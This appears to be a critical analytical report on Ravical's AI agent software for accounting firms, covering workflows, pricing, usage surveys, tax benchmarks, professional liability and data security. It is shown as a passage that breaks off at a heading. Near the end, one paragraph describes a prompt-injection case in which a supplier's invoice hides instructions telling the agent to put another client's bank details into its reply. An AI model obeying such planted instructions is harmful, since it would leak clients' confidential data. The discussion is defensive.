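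The draft suggests a dividend, but the partner remembers from a phone call that the director is about to inherit some money, and changes the advice to a simple repayment. According to Ravical's *AI safety and security built in*, drafts never go to clients without human approval. The firm decides when a senior colleague must also review them. In *Introducing Coaching Mode*, Vandermarliere described an earlier feature that let junior staff answer simple questions directly but sent complex ones to a senior for review.

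Finally, a billing agent proposes a fee, say €400. The director accepts, repays the loan in December and avoids the €4,000 charge, and the firm invoices the €400. But the advice was ready before the director agreed to buy it. If the director had said no, the firm would have used the partner's time and some computing without earning a fee.

### What live bookkeeping adds

If the firm had searched last year's annual accounts, it would have missed every director who had borrowed money since January and contacted some who had already repaid. Yuki, an online bookkeeping system popular in Belgium and the Netherlands, has more recent figures. According to Yuki's *Financials*, the main screen shows current revenue, profit, operating costs, and bank and cash balances. Users can also look up VAT, unpaid customer invoices and the bills a company owes.

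Ravical says accounting firms have used its Yuki connection since early 2025, around the time the company was founded. In the latest version, which Ravical offers in Belgium, agents fetch figures from Yuki when they draft a reply or prepare for a meeting, so nobody has to export anything. The agents also monitor every client's books. Ravical's page about the connection says VAT positions, payment patterns and cash trends can trigger a recommendation.

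For example, a café might have €18,000 in VAT due in three weeks and €11,000 in the bank. If the adviser finds out today, the owner has time to chase unpaid catering invoices or ask the tax authority for an extension. The annual accounts would show the problem months after the deadline.

The books can be incomplete, so Vandermarliere is too generous in calling them "ground truth". If the café's owner hasn't sent in last month's supplier invoices, Yuki will show too much profit and too much VAT to pay, because the café can usually deduct the VAT on those invoices. The shortage might disappear once the invoices arrive. Agents that check the books continuously can raise many such alarms, and advisers may start to ignore them.

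Yuki belongs to Visma, which also owns Silverfin, so for this data Ravical depends on the owner of a product with similar alerts.

### How a senior adviser's method gets into the software

Ravical captures know-how mainly as written instructions. Its *Introducing the AI Architect Space* describes an early version, in which a subject expert at the firm adds rules and context and chooses which sources the agents should rely on. By early September 2026 the company had also released Workflows. According to Ravical, an adviser works through a task in a chat with the agent until the result is right, then selects "Turn into workflow", and the software writes the instructions from the conversation. The firm can attach a template, such as its usual Word report. When a colleague later types a similar request, the software offers to run the workflow.

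Ravical's *Webinar* mentions uses at British firms, including comparing contracts with a standard version, forecasting, and preparing for client meetings. It also says that building a workflow in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude has become straightforward, but Ravical objects that a firm then ends up with many versions of the same process and nobody overseeing them.

Until Workflows came out, Ravical had a similar problem. It admits that the same question could get a slightly different answer on another day, and that two advisers sharing the system could get different approaches. In its May announcement, Ravical had already promised custom workflows and said that every adviser would have access to their firm's best expertise.

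The firm's past work is another source of know-how. Ravical's *Every answer, verified* says the software indexes memos, precedents and partners' earlier decisions alongside the law, and looks them up when relevant. If a partner wrote a good memo on directors' loans three years ago, the software can find it for a junior colleague who doesn't know it exists. But if the law has changed since then, somebody has to mark the memo as out of date.

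Ravical has disclosed less about checklists. Firms can require checks on regulatory language, confidentiality and professional obligations before a message goes out. These are useful, but they don't cover what a tax partner checks when deciding whether a company should pay a dividend. A firm could write the partner's checks into a workflow, though Ravical has published no example.

Reviewers' corrections are harder to assess. An older Ravical help page says the agent learns from what users "accept, reject or modify", but doesn't explain how. The partner replaced the dividend with a repayment because of one director's inheritance. The software should apply that correction to the printing company without recommending repayment to every client. Ravical hasn't explained how the software distinguishes a fact about one client from a lesson for all of them.

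A firm's work could also be used to further train the language model itself. Ravical promises in its contracts not to use customers' inputs, outputs or documents to train the underlying models. The older help page mentions "domain-trained models" but doesn't say what data went into them. It adds that any deeper training would need the firm's explicit approval and that the resulting model would be for that firm alone. Ravical hasn't said whether any firm has agreed to this. Most firms are probably better off with written instructions, because a partner can read and correct them.

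### What if the senior adviser is wrong?

As with the van question, a workflow can spread mistakes. Suppose the partner built the loan workflow from a chat about a dental practice with plenty of cash, where a dividend was the best way to clear the loan. The chat never covered companies short of cash, so the instructions don't either. A company that can't pay its debts shouldn't pay a dividend, and often can't legally. If five of the 20 clients are in that position, all five may get a draft recommending a dividend.

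An adviser has to approve each draft and may notice the problem. But colleagues who have permission only to run a workflow can't see the instructions behind it. They can follow the agent's reasoning for each answer, but a missing check is harder to spot than a faulty one. Comparing the draft with the law may not help either, because everything the draft says about the new charge may be correct.

Separate methods don't prevent such mistakes. If ten advisers each handled directors' loans in their own way, three might forget to check the cash, and the firm might never find out which three. With a shared workflow, the firm can correct the instructions once and use Ravical's audit trail to find the clients who received the bad advice. The risk justifies testing a shared method carefully, but it is a weak reason to go without one.

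Meta (2026) has described in detail how such testing can work. It built an agent for one area of its own compliance work. More than 200 files record what the organisation knows and the positions it takes, and separate "recipes" set out the steps of an analysis. When an expert corrects an answer, the system checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from the files it had. If so, the recipe is at fault, and if not, some knowledge is missing. When experts disagree, the question goes to them for discussion.

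The system then proposes a small edit, and a second agent, which doesn't know the reason for the edit, looks for contradictions. The main agent reruns the original case and a set of older test questions, and a human expert approves the change. The corrected case becomes a permanent test. In the loan example, a later edit that brought back the dividend mistake would fail the test about a company with no cash.

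Meta reports that over six weeks no correction made the agent worse on its existing tests. But it gives no accuracy figures, and the experts' own judgements set the standard for a correct answer. If all the experts at a firm misunderstood the same rule, this process would preserve their mistake.

Ravical lets colleagues with editing rights help test a workflow before publication, but it hasn't described a similar routine for later corrections. A firm could do some of this itself by having a second partner test the loan workflow on ten old files, including those of a company short of cash and one making a loss, before it is published and again whenever the law changes.

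### Running and monitoring the agents

On 27 May, three weeks after the launch, Ravical's chief technology officer, Ken Bastiaensen, spoke at the AWS Summit, Amazon's cloud-computing event. Ravical's *Deploying AI agents at scale* summarises the talk, which covered security, costs, testing and monitoring. The summary names the methods but gives no results.

One method was the shadow run, which usually means running a new version of an agent on real work without anyone acting on its output. Ravical could, for example, run a new language model on the 20 loan reviews alongside the current one and compare the drafts before switching. Bastiaensen also discussed large-scale tests and ways to monitor quality as more people use the agents. Ravical hasn't published error rates from any of these, or said whether it tests each firm's own workflows the same way.

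Costs matter more for software that monitors every client than for a chatbot that runs only when asked a question. AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Ravical has published no prices, so the ones here are invented. If monitoring one client cost 5 cents a day, monitoring 600 would cost about €11,000 a year. At 50 cents a day, it would cost about €110,000, which is more than many firms would earn from the extra work.

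Agents can be made cheaper to run. Meta reports that its agent used about 80% fewer tokens per turn once it loaded only the files it needed for each step. Ravical says it uses "triage agents" to filter out unnecessary processing, but doesn't say how much they save. If Ravical's fee depends on the work a firm sells, it has a good reason to keep costs down, since it would earn nothing from searches that don't lead to a sale.

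### What to charge when the work takes an hour

Suppose each of the 20 loan reviews used to take four hours and now takes one, including the partner's checks.

| | Without Workspace | With Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 reviews | 80 hours | 20 hours |
| Income at €100 an hour | €8,000 | €2,000 |
| Income at a fixed €400 per review | €8,000 | €8,000 |

If it bills by the hour, the firm is €6,000 worse off until it sells the spare time. At the launch, Van Der Gucht gave the example of a VAT return that used to take three hours and now takes twenty minutes, which at €100 an hour would cut the bill from €300 to €33. These times are probably illustrative, since Ravical gave no measurements to support them and Van Der Gucht had written in *Beyond Efficiency* that most compliance workflows were already "fairly optimised".

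A fixed €400 fee protects the firm's income, but it doesn't depend on how much the client saves. Under value-based pricing, the director who owes €80,000 might pay €800 for the same hour of work, because that director stands to save twice as much as the one who owes €40,000.

Ravical's pricing engine, the billing agent from the loan example, is supposed to help set such prices. It uses the firm's past prices, the client's circumstances and the value of the finished work. According to the launch announcement, it supports pricing decisions, but according to an undated invitation to a Ravical demonstration, it makes them, after the firm's approval. At launch, the engine was used only after an adviser had reviewed the work, which is late because most clients want to know the price before they agree to the work. Ravical's *Product update* (2026), published in August, added estimated fee ranges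 for new opportunities, based on the firm's own pricing strategy.

Ravical hasn't published a formula or a worked example. Past prices are an awkward guide, because a firm that billed by the hour charged €400 for a loan review only because it took four hours. An engine that relies on those prices may suggest €400 again. The value to the client is easy to calculate when the law imposes a 10% charge, but much harder for something like a cash-flow forecast.

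The Journal of Accountancy suggests a simpler method, in which a firm sets a base fee for each service and multiplies it according to complexity and frequency. For example, a €200 base fee for a loan review might double when a company has several directors. A firm can explain this to a client more easily than a price from an AI agent, though complexity reflects the firm's effort more than the client's benefit.

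Firms seem to need help with pricing. Van Der Gucht says in *Ravical launches platform for consultancies considering life after the billable hour* (2026) that firms have less trouble adopting AI than working out "how to price it". Thomson Reuters' *Tax Pricing Survey 2025* (2025) also found that tax firms lacked data for comparing prices, and that some of their staff lacked confidence in pricing by value. Ravical's engine can show a firm its own past fees, but probably not what competitors charge, because Ravical promises not to use one firm's data to improve another firm's agent.

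Ravical argues that hourly billing is failing, and cites as evidence a 14% fee cut that the accounting firm KPMG won from its own auditor, Grant Thornton. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report, confirms the figure. KPMG International, the organisation that coordinates KPMG's national firms, paid $357,000 for its 2025 audit, down from $416,000 the year before. People familiar with the talks said KPMG argued that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor.

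Ravical doesn't mention that KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so nobody outside the talks can say how much of the 14% cut was due to AI. Ravical says the cut prompted an "industry-wide reckoning", but a survey published a few months before the news came out found that average audit fees had risen in all but one of the European countries it covered. Ravical also misdates the negotiation, which took place in 2025, not "earlier this year".

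The case doesn't really support value-based pricing either. KPMG argued that the work now cost less to do, and a client can say this about a fixed fee as easily as an hourly one. The printing company's director could ask why the firm charged €400 for an hour's work. The firm can point to the €4,000 saving, which may be enough if no other accountant had noticed the problem. It can't justify its fee for a VAT return this way, because any nearby firm with similar software can also prepare one in twenty minutes.

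KPMG takes a different view when it is the seller. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing*, KPMG's global head of advisory calls value-based pricing "incredibly important" where AI allows more comprehensive work. The American firm RKL is trying value-based pricing with several dozen new clients. Jonathan Clark, a partner there, says clients can benefit too, because with hourly billing they often don't know the final price at the start.

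*Ravical launches Workspace to back value-based pricing* (Bacudo, 2026) names partners' incentives and clients' habits as obstacles to the change. If a firm awards bonuses for hours billed, a partner who finishes a loan review in one hour instead of four will look less productive, whatever the client pays. Software can suggest a different fee, but the partners would have to change the bonus scheme themselves.

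## June 2026: what users report gaining, and what other studies found

In June 2026, a month after launching Workspace, Ravical asked 47 advisers at 21 of its customer firms across Europe what they gained from the software. They reported saving an average of 3.7 hours a week. Ravical (2026) published the answers in its return on investment (ROI) report, along with a claim that revenue per existing client had grown by 17%.

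The time saving is plausible, and a study of similar tools found something close to it. The revenue figure is much harder to assess, because Ravical doesn't explain where it comes from.

### Where the 3.7 hours come from

Every respondent reported saving time, and the median was about the same as the average, so a few very high answers didn't pull the average up. One in three saved at least five hours, so the other two-thirds must have saved about three hours or less on average.

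| Used for | Share of advisers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Client emails | 94% | 44 |
| Knowledge questions | 87% | 41 |
| Documents | 68% | 32 |
| Interactive reports | 34% | 16 |
| Their own workflows | 21% | 10 |

Only about ten people used their own workflows, and Ravical says the gains came "almost entirely from single actions", such as one email or one analysis. The survey is therefore weak evidence about work across a firm's whole client base, which Workspace is meant for. Ravical expects workflows to bring the next big saving. It may be right, but in June most of these firms were only starting to introduce them.

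Some customers describe much larger savings on particular jobs. On Ravical's home page, Joeri Adriaens, a partner at the Belgian firm liberoo, says a financial report on a company that a client wanted to buy into took minutes instead of half a day. An adviser who did this once a month would save about an hour a week, so large savings on single jobs are consistent with a fairly modest average.

The hours saved are the advisers' own estimates, though Ravical calls them "real and measured". An adviser may remember that a reply took four minutes instead of ten, but forget the five minutes spent tracking down a wrong figure in another draft. Ravical doesn't say whether it asked respondents to subtract the time they spent checking.

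It also describes "a distinct group" who objected to the question because they spend as long on each client as before and give more thorough advice. Yet Ravical says that every respondent saved time. Both could be true if these advisers saved an hour on emails and spent it on the same client's tax planning, in which case the firm couldn't sell that hour to anyone else.

Ravical doesn't explain how it chose the 47 advisers or how many others it asked. It describes them as people who use the software every day, so the results leave out anyone who tried it and stopped. There were only about two respondents per firm, so some firms may have put forward their keenest users.

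The published results include no comparison group either. Ravical could have tested its main argument for shared AI by asking the same question of colleagues who use only ChatGPT. If they also saved three hours a week, the shared system would account for less than an hour of the 3.7 hours saved.

The home page also advertises "16+ hours saved per month", which is probably the same result, since 3.7 hours a week over 52 weeks averages about 16 hours a month. That assumes no time off. With 46 working weeks a year, the average is about 14 hours a month.

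### Did revenue per client grow by 17%?

With 17% growth, a client who used to pay €5,000 a year would now pay €5,850. Ravical doesn't say what period the figure covers, how many firms supplied it or how the company calculated it. Most respondents had used the software for only a few months, so if the 17% is growth over a full year, part of it probably happened before they started using the software.

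*The People Problem in Accounting* (2026), Ravical's own report on UK firms, says that revenue per client was growing and attributes much of the growth to higher compliance fees and changes in the mix of clients. If a firm raised all its prices by 6% because salaries had gone up, those 6 points would be part of the 17%, whatever software the firm used. Ravical could separate the effect of its software from other growth by comparing its customers with similar firms, or with their own growth in the year before they signed up.

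The most specific claim about income comes from Chris Reeve, owner of the British firm Gascoynes, who says on Ravical's home page that tax planning fees are "up 49% year on year", almost all of it from existing clients. This is one customer's testimonial, which Ravical chose. He gives no starting amount, so the increase could be about £10,000 on £20,000 or £100,000 on £200,000.

Reeve also says that complex work such as inheritance tax used to go to outside specialists, so some of the growth may be fees that clients used to pay someone else. Gascoynes still gains that income, but its own staff now have to do the work and take responsibility for it. Inheritance tax relief for farms and family businesses also became less generous in April 2026, which probably sent more owners to their accountants.

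In a second testimonial, in the ROI report, Reeve describes getting the firm's databases to "all talk together" as an aim. This suggests the firm was still setting up its system, so Ravical may not have been fully in place for the whole year of growth. The 49% could still be accurate, but it isn't a reliable figure for another firm's budget.

### A study of 277 accountants

Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, published in August 2025, reports a time saving of about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. The figure comes from a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who worked with an unnamed company that sells AI-based accounting software.

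Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants about their clients, hours, tasks and use of AI, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) describes the 79 as companies whose transactions the researchers analysed, so they were most likely clients of accountants rather than accounting firms.

The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the paper at length. Nine respondents worked for the study's partner company, and nearly all the others used its software. Even so, only about 10% used AI in their daily routines, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

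| Measure | AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Closing the month's books | 7.5 days sooner |
| Billable hours | 21% higher |
| Clients supported in a week | 55% more |
| Share of the week spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower, for extensive users |
| Number of accounts used to sort transactions | 12% higher |

Accountants took about 21.6 days on average to close a month's books, so closing them 7.5 days sooner means finishing about two weeks after the month ends. This could help with advice as well as compliance. If a café is running short of cash in March, its accountant would see the finished figures in mid-April instead of a week later.

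The 55% refers to the number of clients an accountant works on in a given week. CFO Brew notes that the study found no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall. For example, an accountant with 20 clients might work on 14 of them in a week instead of nine. The accountant would still have 20 clients, though they may get quicker service.

The 21% increase is harder to explain. Advisers at the invented firm described earlier bill about 30 hours a week, so 21% more would be over six hours, but doing less data entry freed only about 3.5. The researchers suggest that AI turns "previously non-productive time into client-facing work", in a passage that CFO Dive quotes. That may explain part of the increase, but AI users may also have worked longer days, or accountants who already had more work may have been keener to try AI.

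More detailed accounts aren't necessarily more accurate. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025), an article from Stanford, gives an example of added detail in which AI helped split payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. A client can learn more from the split, but only if the software puts each payment in the right category.

The study's main limit is that nobody assigned the firms to use AI. Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this in *Human + AI in Accounting*, the study's entry in a public registry of trials. A well-organised firm may adopt new software early and also close its books early, even if the software makes little difference.

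*Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024), the researchers' first registration, described a planned randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. The 2025 working paper included a pilot experiment of this kind, in which participants with AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The pilot is better evidence that AI helps with a basic bookkeeping task, but it doesn't test whether a firm bills more hours.

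All these results come from the working paper. EconPapers lists a later version, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026, and its figures should take precedence wherever the two differ.

The study also covers different work from much of what Ravical promises to do. Accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and, Murray reports, rarely for tax strategy or valuation. Experienced accountants gained the most because they stepped in when the software was unsure, while junior staff were more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion. This difference is a warning for firms such as V&M, whose partner Kjell Nauwelaerts says Ravical lets the whole team handle tasks that a partner used to do.

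*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people using AI scored 17% higher on quality in a document comprehension task than a control group, and their average completion time was 34% better. In a data task, their quality scores were 12% lower and they were no faster. The participants weren't accountants, but the difference between the tasks is relevant to Ravical's customers. They mostly use it for emails, questions and documents, which are closer to the first task, while a review of directors' loans depends on getting the numbers right.

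In a newer survey of 1,000 accountants in the United States, 84% named time saved as a key benefit of AI tax research, according to LEA Global's *Blue J and CPA.com Release the 2026 AI Tax Research Solution Outlook* (2026). Blue J sells a tax research tool. The survey figure doesn't measure how many hours a firm can expect to save.

The 3.5 hours is time moved out of data entry, while Ravical's 3.7 hours is mostly time saved on messages and documents. Although they measure different things, both figures suggest that half a day a week is a reasonable estimate for people who use such tools heavily.

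### What is half a day a week worth?

Over the 46 working weeks used earlier, Ravical's average comes to about 170 hours for each adviser.

3.7 hours × 46 weeks = 170 hours a year

At the invented firm's rate of £100 an hour, that time is worth £17,000. Whether the firm earns any of that money depends on how it charges and whether clients were already paying for those hours.

| Change in yearly income per adviser | Hourly billing, clients paid for the saved hours | Hourly billing, clients didn't pay for them | Fixed fees |
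|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells the time | No change | +£17,000 | +£17,000 |
| The firm leaves it unused | −£17,000 | No change | No change |

The first column applies if the firm used to charge for the saved hours, as with the ten-hour job that AI cut to six. Selling those hours again only gets the firm back to where it started. The second column applies if the firm never charged for them, as some firms don't for short emails. Since 94% of the advisers used Ravical for email, a firm should check whether it charges for time spent on email before it buys the software.

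The fixed-fee column suits Ravical's argument for value-based pricing, but it holds only while clients accept the old fees.

If the firm's ten advisers sold every saved hour, they could add at most £170,000 to the existing £1.4 million, an increase of about 12% before paying for Ravical. The ROI report gives a higher figure, 17%. Selling saved time could produce that much growth by itself if advisers billed only about 1,000 hours a year to begin with. Otherwise, the firms must also have raised their prices or found other income.

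Firms are unlikely to sell every hour they save. Over a five-day week, 3.7 hours is about 44 minutes a day, and much of it probably comes in pieces of a few minutes between emails. An adviser can answer another message in a few minutes but can't easily prepare a succession plan. Managers would have to rearrange people's work to combine those minutes into free afternoons.

### Would firms use the time to sell advice?

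Two months before the ROI report's survey, Callewaert (2026) reported in *New research from Ravical*, a press release of 15 April, that 94% of firms said they would not use time saved by AI to earn more from higher-value work. Yet 89% expected their future margin growth to come from such work.

The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 500 senior people who assess or buy software for UK accounting firms with over 50 staff. Ravical asked what they would do if technology freed up 20% more capacity. That is eight hours in a 40-hour week, over twice the saving in the ROI report. Only 6% said they would turn that capacity directly into advisory revenue, and the 94% figure covers everyone else.

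Most of the other answers, though, describe obstacles rather than plans for the time. A quarter said their teams were good at compliance but not at spotting opportunities for advice, and another quarter said their teams were not good at selling advice. Partners who chose these answers may still want to sell more of it.

A second question was clearer. Ravical asked how firms would use the time if AI cut the effort of compliance work by a third.

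| Use of the freed time | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| More advisory services for existing clients | 29% |
| More compliance clients at a lower cost | 28% |
| Shorter working hours or better staff retention | 26% |
| Fewer staff | 17% |

On this question, 71% would not put the time into advice, a fairer headline figure than 94%. Ravical mixes the two questions by presenting the last three answers as the plans of the 94%, but those answers add up to 71%. It also describes the same 28% as firms that would clear compliance backlogs. New clients add income, while clearing a backlog mostly brings forward fees the firm would have earned anyway.

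At face value, 57% of these firms would try to sell the saved time in some form. The 26% that prefer shorter hours would earn nothing extra, but they might lose fewer people, which is valuable if replacements are hard to find. The other 17% would cut staff. At the invented firm, the ten advisers would together save 1,700 hours a year, a little less than one full-time adviser works, so nine people could nearly do the work of ten.

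In the February survey, a lack of time or capacity was the most commonly cited challenge to growing advisory work, at 38%. A lack of people with the right skills came third, at 32%. Firms seem to be short of both, although Ravical concludes from the survey that the problem "was never a lack of hours".

If skills are the larger problem, as Ravical believes, then hours saved are a poor measure of its software's value. A better measure would be how much of the software's suggested advice clients buy. The closest figure in the ROI report is that 34% of advisers, about 16 people, use interactive reports to talk to clients about work that Ravical has spotted. Ravical doesn't say how many of those clients paid for the work.

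## August 2026: checking answers and protecting client data

On 4 August 2026, Ravical announced an update that helps advisers check the AI's tax answers against legislation and lets administrators restrict what the AI can read. Both features matter more as a firm gives more work to one shared system.

Ravical said the update expanded the software's legal knowledge in all three of the company's "core markets", but the announcement named only the UK (Bacudo, 2026, *Ravical adds AI governance tools for accountancy firms*). By late October the company listed four main markets, so a Belgian, Dutch or German firm should ask how well the software covers its country's law.

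### How a citation helps a reviewer

Ravical says every answer comes with the article, paragraph and quoted passage it relies on. The August announcement makes the weaker claim that advisers can "increasingly" verify answers this way. The software determines which country's law applies to each client and question, and searches official sources and the web as they stand that day. It also separates what the law says from what the tax authority accepts in practice.

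In the earlier example, a printing company's director owes it €40,000 and faces a 10% charge. Suppose the AI drafts an email saying that loans under €50,000 are exempt, and cites article 12, paragraph 3. The partner opens the law and finds that article 12 has only two paragraphs. The partner has caught an invented exemption in under a minute. Without the citation, the partner might have had to read the whole law to be sure there was no such rule.

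Even if the law did exempt companies less than three years old, the draft could apply the exemption wrongly. It could quote the right paragraph word for word but say the printing company is exempt because it dates from 2024, which is actually the year it became the firm's client. Its owner founded it in 2011, so the director would still have to pay €4,000.

To catch this mistake, the partner has to check the company's records as well as the law. Ravical also shows how the agent applied the rule to the client's facts, so the partner can at least see which date it used. Ravical promises that a partner "can sign off in seconds", which is reasonable for checking a quotation, but checking the facts usually takes longer.

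AI can also give a real tax rule from the wrong country. Ross Martin's *SME Tax Update 14 May 2026* (2026), a British tax newsletter, reports that HMRC is seeing more late VAT returns when the deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, apparently because taxpayers and their agents relied on incorrect information from AI. The newsletter doesn't specify the incorrect information, but some American tax deadlines move to the next working day, so chatbots may have been repeating an American rule to British businesses.

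### How often do language models get tax right?

None of the independent tests described here covers Ravical's software. They show how well the language models available in 2026 do similar work, mostly under US law.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated on 4 September, covers 193 research questions, most of them on US corporate tax. The 18 models tested could search the web, look up laws and read documents before answering. Tax professionals listed an average of about 24 required points for each question, and another AI model graded the answers. An answer that missed an essential point, such as the controlling section of the tax code, scored zero.

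One published question asks how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same check, on how New York handles credits that a partner receives from several businesses. A reviewer who looked only at the citations could easily miss the gap, as with the loan workflow that lacked a cash check.

Vals AI also checks whether cited sources exist. An answer loses 30% of its score if none of its sources exist and 15% if half do. Across the whole test, roughly 800 tool calls, about one in 200, failed because a model looked up a citation that didn't exist, often a wrong section number. A failed lookup lets a model correct the reference before it answers, which is a good argument for connecting AI to legal sources instead of relying on what it learned in training.

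Two other tests cover personal tax returns. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, gave nine AI models 55 invented US returns to complete, with 30 minutes for each return. The models could get some facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right question. Advisers often have to do the same, since clients rarely send everything at once. The share of returns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got fully right rose by 7.3 percentage points when it had access to official tax documents.

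*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) gave models all the facts for 51 US tax returns. Some models calculated the tax directly, with or without web search. Others wrote a program from the official instructions, corrected it using a separate set of returns and then ran it on the test cases.

The main new bookkeeping test, from July, is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Nine models tried each of 160 tasks eight times. The tasks, such as finding out why two sets of records disagree, were set in ten invented companies. The AI training company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells its own AI for accounting.

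| Work tested | Best score with partial credit | Completely right |
|---|---|---|
| US corporate tax questions | 77.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 49.2% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| US returns with some facts held back | 91.9% of key fields (Claude Fable 5.1) | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| US returns, model calculates with web search | 89.0% of fields (Claude Opus 5.5) | 66.0% (GPT-6) |
| US returns, model writes a program | 100% of fields (GPT-6) | 100% (GPT-6) |
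| Bookkeeping | 56.4% of criteria (Claude Fable 5) | 21.5% at least once in eight tries (Muse Spark 1.1); 2.6% in all eight (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The last column is much lower in most rows because one mistake fails the whole task. The bookkeeping tasks had about 14 criteria each. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would complete about 23% of such tasks without a mistake. Even so, 2.6% is very low for work that a firm has to repeat correctly every month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* adds that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

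GPT-6's perfect score is good news for firms that already use tax software. Without a program or web search, the same model got 38% of returns right. Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably scored the programs on 40 returns and the direct calculations on 50, so the comparison may not be exact, but that can't explain such a large gap. An ordinary program applies the same rule every time, so a firm should let its tax software do the calculation and use the AI to find the right figures to enter. Ravical fits this division of work because it connects to a firm's tax software and doesn't replace it.

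It is harder to say how much a specialist product adds to a general model. In the bookkeeping test, software designed to imitate Ramp's accounting system raised scores by only 1.2 points on average over a simple set-up. But Benchek and colleagues left out Ramp's specialised instructions and its methods for learning from past work. Such instructions are a large part of what Ravical sells, so the result is little help in judging Ravical's value.

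Models have improved quickly since July 2025, when the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) got less than a third of US returns right. The one test here on European law, *SteuerLLM* (2026), is already out of date too. Published in February, it found that most general-purpose open models scored below 25% on German tax exams, but many stronger models have come out since. Ravical's customers therefore have little independent evidence on how current models handle Belgian, Dutch, German or British tax.

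The tests contain mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in another US tax test because the program that produced them had let a tax figure fall below zero. A model that correctly followed the official form could be marked wrong, and the corrections could change a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

A firm could learn more by testing the AI on its own old files, as with the loan workflow. It might include some questions where an important fact is hidden in an attachment, and count how many of the answers a partner would have sent.

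### Who answers for wrong advice?

If the partner approves the email about the printing company, the director will blame the firm for the €4,000, and professional rules support holding the firm responsible. Seven UK professional bodies maintain a shared code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation, and they published guidance on using AI under it on 19 January 2026. Cattell (2026), in *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*, says members who do tax work must follow the code. According to the magazine Tax Adviser, advisers "remain responsible for the work produced" and must oversee the AI properly.

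ACCA's *New PCRT guidance issued* adds that AI outputs alone "are not authoritative tax or legal advice". This also applies to answers with many citations. An adviser can't defend a wrong answer by showing that the software gave it, though the sources and review record may help show that the adviser took care.

ICAEW's *Topical guidance application of PCRT to ethical use of artificial intelligence tools* also says a member who isn't familiar with AI may need to consult a specialist before using it in a client's work. For a small firm, this could mean asking an independent specialist to explain what Ravical's agents can read and how they fail, instead of relying on the sales demonstration.

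Ravical lets each firm decide when a senior colleague reviews a draft. A firm that lets trainees approve everything to save time is still responsible for the advice they send. Its contract with Ravical would determine whether it could recover any of its losses from the company.

UK tax tribunals have already dealt with invented case law. In *Omar Rafique v HMRC*, Ross Martin reports, an individual repeatedly sent AI-generated correspondence citing cases that didn't exist. Looking up each case would have shown this. The report doesn't describe Rafique as an adviser, so the decision doesn't settle what happens to a firm that does the same. But Ross Martin's *New guidance on use of AI in tax published* says recent cases have also caught out tax advisers who relied on AI.

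These rules are British, and accountants in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands answer to their own professional bodies. The UK rules may also develop further. Sage's *AI ethics and compliance* says CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, had drafted a statement on the ethical use of AI and planned to discuss it on 25 September 2026.

### One system that can read every client's files

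If Anna pastes the joinery company's accounts into an insecure chatbot, she puts one client's data at risk. The risk is greater when a firm connects its email, bookkeeping and documents to one system, because a stolen administrator password could expose the files of all 600 clients. Those files may include salaries, bank details, divorce settlements and plans to sell a business.

Confidential data could also be exposed inside the firm. Ravical's agent can read only what the person using it is allowed to read, which is sensible but relies on the firm having set its permissions correctly. Many offices have old, unused folders that all staff can open. If one of them contains the partners' pay, an agent could find it in seconds while answering an innocent question about salary costs.

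The August update lets administrators reduce these risks by limiting the AI to selected clients, blocking sensitive files and folders, and setting permissions for each user. For example, if two clients are bidding for the same bakery chain, the firm can hide each bid from the team advising the other bidder.

Blocking files can also keep relevant information out of the AI's advice. If the firm blocks a folder about a director's divorce, the AI may recommend a dividend without accounting for the fact that the director is about to transfer half the shares to a former spouse. Someone who knows what is in the folder then needs to review the draft.

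Ravical says it keeps each client's data in a separate context so information can't leak between clients. It doesn't explain how this works with an accounting firm's past memos, which the software also searches. A memo on how one client reduced its tax before a sale could help the next client who wants to sell, but it may contain the first client's name and sale price. A firm should remove such details before adding a memo to the shared library.

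Ravical's descriptions of what the AI remembers also conflict. On an undated help page, Ravical says it confines each agent to its assigned mailbox and that a firm must explicitly enable memory of a client. On its page about source tracing, also undated, it promises "Client memory by default", covering every conversation, document and decision tied to a client. Under the second description, a remark in one adviser's email could appear in a colleague's draft. The help page may describe an older version of the product.

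Outsiders can also try to manipulate an AI agent through the documents it reads. A supplier's invoice might contain hidden instructions to include another client's bank details in the agent's reply. Ravical says it treats outside content as untrusted and keeps each client's data separate, and an adviser has to approve the reply before it leaves the firm. These precautions should help, but Ravical has published no test of how well they work against such attacks.

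Ravical says it processes data in EU data centres and that the companies supplying its language models don't retain any of it. Ravical keeps logs of prompts, answers and the sources the agents used. A firm can use the logs to show how it reached its advice, but they also contain confidential information, so the firm needs a date for deleting them. The August announcement mentions "secure data lifecycle processes" but doesn't specify how long Ravical keeps anything.

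### What ISO 27001 certification shows

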